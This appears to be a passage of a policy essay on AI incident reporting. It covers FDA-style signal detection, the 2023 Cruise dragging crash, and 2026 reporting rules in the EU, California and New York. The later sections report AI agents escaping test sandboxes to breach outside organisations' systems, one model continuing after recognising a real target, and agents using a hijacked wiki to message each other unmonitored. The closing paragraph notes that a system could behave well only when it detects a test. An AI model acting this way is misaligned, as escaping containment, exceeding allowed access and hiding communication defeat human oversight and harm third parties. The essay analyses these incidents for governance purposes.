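They argue that some reports should be compulsory because voluntary systems miss too much, even if those systems protect the people who report. They also want to keep the compulsory list short, since an agency with too many trivial reports will have trouble finding the serious ones. This concern is realistic given that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone. A short list also costs companies less, which makes them more likely to comply in good faith. Regulators could then lengthen it as they learn.

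Reporting suits unknown unknowns because people can report a harm without knowing what caused it. The FDA accepts reports of any harm that might be linked to a drug or device, without specifying the risks in advance, and it notes whether anyone has documented such an event before. These reports can reveal problems that a predetermined change control plan doesn't cover. For example, if a hospital's new scanner makes a diagnostic model less accurate, a radiologist may be the first to notice, without knowing why.

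However, the compulsory half of the proposal depends on a list of severe events that somebody has to write. A completely new kind of failure may appear only in the voluntary half, where people have the least reason to report it.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

People can't report a harm they haven't recognised. A study by the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals miss about half of all cases of harm to patients, even though trained staff see those patients every day (cited in Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad.

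The number of reports also means little unless regulators know how many times people used the product. For example, if hospitals report the emergencies that two AI systems miss on chest scans, regulators need to know how many scans each system read to compare how often they miss one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported misses | 40 | 10 |
| Scans read | 4,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Reported misses per million scans | 10 | 50 |
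| Share of misses that hospitals report | 5% | 50% |
| Actual misses per million scans | 200 | 100 |

System A is worse than System B and has more reports. B has more reports per scan because A's hospitals report so few of its misses. A regulator usually knows only the number of reports, in the first row. Developers could supply the number of scans, in the second row, and Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such figures as an unsolved problem for their proposal. The figure in the fourth row is harder to get, since it requires counting misses that nobody reported.

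Drug regulators partly avoid the problem by comparing types of report. Suppose hospitals have filed 200 reports about system A, of which 40 concern missed emergencies, and 5,000 reports about all other systems, of which 100 do. The proportional reporting ratio is

(40 / 200) / (100 / 5,000) = 0.20 / 0.02 = 10

Missed emergencies make up ten times as large a share of A's reports as of everyone else's. This calculation doesn't require the number of scans, and it still works if A's hospitals report only 5% of their problems, as long as they under-report every type equally. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault, because publicity about one problem can make people report it more often. Researchers have used related methods on the FDA's public database to find early signs of drug interactions.

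Regulators can also look for harm themselves. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink repeatedly analyses medical records for signs of side effects, so regulators can calculate how often they occur without waiting for doctors to file reports. Gailmard and colleagues also describe RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators that began in 1998. It discovered harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had both missed. Such searches require more money and better access to data, and analysts still have to choose which outcomes to count.

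### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Even if people notice a surprising failure quickly, a regulator may hear only part of what happened. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. But it had misclassified the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024), and it then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her.

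Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but it was dangerous here because the software had misjudged where the woman was. Most human drivers who had just hit someone would have stayed still until they knew where the person was. The harm and each of the events leading to it were familiar, but Cruise had apparently not planned for this combination. It is unclear whether any of its engineers had thought of it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, covers how the company dealt with officials but not the safety of its cars.

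Cruise employees soon learned about the dragging. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and took photographs. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director posted a message saying that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met federal, state and city officials later that day. By then, the dragging was in the hidden pane of the Johari window, and Cruise only had to disclose it for the officials to know too.

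According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff meant to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, though it was the worst part of what their car did. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, and they told officials, correctly, that the Nissan was responsible for it.

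California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm conducted 88 interviews and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Its finding now looks lenient. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging, and a bad internet connection can't explain an omission from a written report. In 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for those reports. It also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors,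 that it had submitted a false report.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Other developers could read about the crash and check their own cars, but a recall obliges only the manufacturer that issues it.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Cruise had to file those written reports under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and has since amended. Newer laws impose similar duties on AI developers.

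| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order on automated vehicles, as amended in June 2025 | A crash that kills someone, sends them to hospital or meets other severity criteria | 5 days, previously 1 day |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death, or other serious harm to people, property, the environment or basic rights | 15 days, or less for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure |
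| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| The same code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

NHTSA's rule works well for unforeseen causes, because a company must report a serious crash whether or not it understands what happened. The rule also applies if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by handing control to a person at the last moment. But the rule covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything, which could easily have happened during the San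 Francisco power cut.

The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and analyse the data, which should reveal some problems that nobody reports. But the provider writes the monitoring plan, so the plan may not cover the effects of a hazard the provider hasn't considered. The Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which include these duties.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it.

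### AI agents outside their test environments

In the most important AI incidents of 2026, as with the two flights over Virginia, earlier warnings had failed to reach the people who could have used them. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises the company's later technical report. In late May, an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop.

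OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But both signals were on record before the breach, so the company can't reasonably call the escape an unknown unknown, though how far the agents would go after escaping may well have been one.

OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July led Anthropic to begin searching the records of its own security tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that they weren't.

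Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, although the earliest dated from April and the evidence had been in its files for about three months. If OpenAI had shared its warning in May, Anthropic might have looked two months earlier. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third. On 29 July, Irregular also told OpenAI that its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test. One disclosure that no law clearly required had therefore helped to uncover a similar problem at two companies.

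Anthropic's figures include a denominator, which few incident reports do. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the tests encouraged hacking and ran without the usual safeguards, and four of the six runs came from the same exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That is plausible for most of the runs, because Claude's instructions were misleading. But in the four runs from that exercise, an older model identified the target as real and continued.

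Some people take this as an argument for voluntary reporting. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from coming forward, which would leave governments and industry knowing less. The risk is real, because a company that searches 141,006 records and finds three incidents can look worse than a competitor that never searched. A regulator could reduce it by requiring every large developer to search and publish how much it searched.

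Another case shows the limits of relying on companies to report failures voluntarily. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and no existing monitoring had caught it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. Eleven days later, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. Both are useful, but the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change or abandon it.

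### Incidents that fit no category

The wiki incident also exposed a gap in the rules. The EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an agent-filled wiki doesn't fit neatly into either category. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. OpenAI eventually filed a report with the Commission, which would not disclose when the report arrived.

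The laws of California, New York and Illinois have a similar gap. They define a "critical safety incident" in identical words (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four types of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

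Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach clearly meets these conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may not have tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the breach probably meets that condition. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to establish. A company may not know whether an incident meets it until somebody investigates, and the main purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

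They suggest basing the duty to report on what regulators could learn. Companies would report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology, or expose a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. This suits unknown unknowns better than a list of harms does, and it would probably have covered the wiki.

The word "unexpected" is a weakness in the proposal, because language models do unexpected things every day and a company that wanted to keep quiet could claim it had expected the behaviour. Regulators could solve part of this problem by requiring companies to record their predictions before each major test. Any event outside those predictions would then count as unexpected, whatever the company said afterwards. Arnold and Llerena would also keep reports simple, let companies combine minor ones in periodic filings, and ask for details only about incidents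 that warrant them. This would address much of the concern that reports could overwhelm an agency.

The rules also focus on the period after release, which is the wrong stage for these incidents. Gailmard and colleagues designed their system for products in use, and the main duties for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market. But OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face intrusion to an internal research model that it never released.

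### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission is now testing how far its powers reach. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews reporting that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

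Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

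The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in the real world, but lawmakers were probably thinking of planned trials, not accidental escapes.

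If the defence succeeds, companies will have to report some failures of the models they sell but not worse failures of stronger models they use only internally. That would be strange for a law about the risks of the most capable models, because developers often use new models internally first, with fewer safeguards. The Commission could still propose an amendment or ask companies to share such incidents voluntarily. Either would be much faster than waiting for a court to interpret the exemption.

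### When there may be no second chance

The main objection to learning from incidents is that an incident has to happen first. Suppose an unforeseen hazard would cause ten separate crashes, each killing ten people. If investigators understand the first crash and regulators act at once, they can save up to 90 of the 100 people. If the same hazard would kill all 100 in a single event, even a perfect investigation would save none of them. The more of the harm the first event causes, the less a reporting system can prevent. If the harm is irreversible on a global scale, nobody may be able to apply the lesson.

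Supporters can reply that disasters often have smaller predecessors. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence partly melted the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had written memos about the danger, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning. OpenAI's alerts in May and June were also smaller predecessors of the July breach.

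This is the best argument for collecting near misses as well as accidents. Regulators would have had time to act in each case if somebody had reported it and they had understood it. A law that applies only after an injury would not have covered any of them. Releasing a system in stages helps for a similar reason.

Incident reports can't warn regulators of every hazard. Like near-miss statistics for cars, they help only if danger builds up gradually. Some harms, such as the damage from chlorofluorocarbons, go on for decades before anyone notices. An AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test could also leave few near misses to report. In such cases, a regulator couldn't tell from an empty incident file whether the system was safe, and would need some other reason to allow its release.
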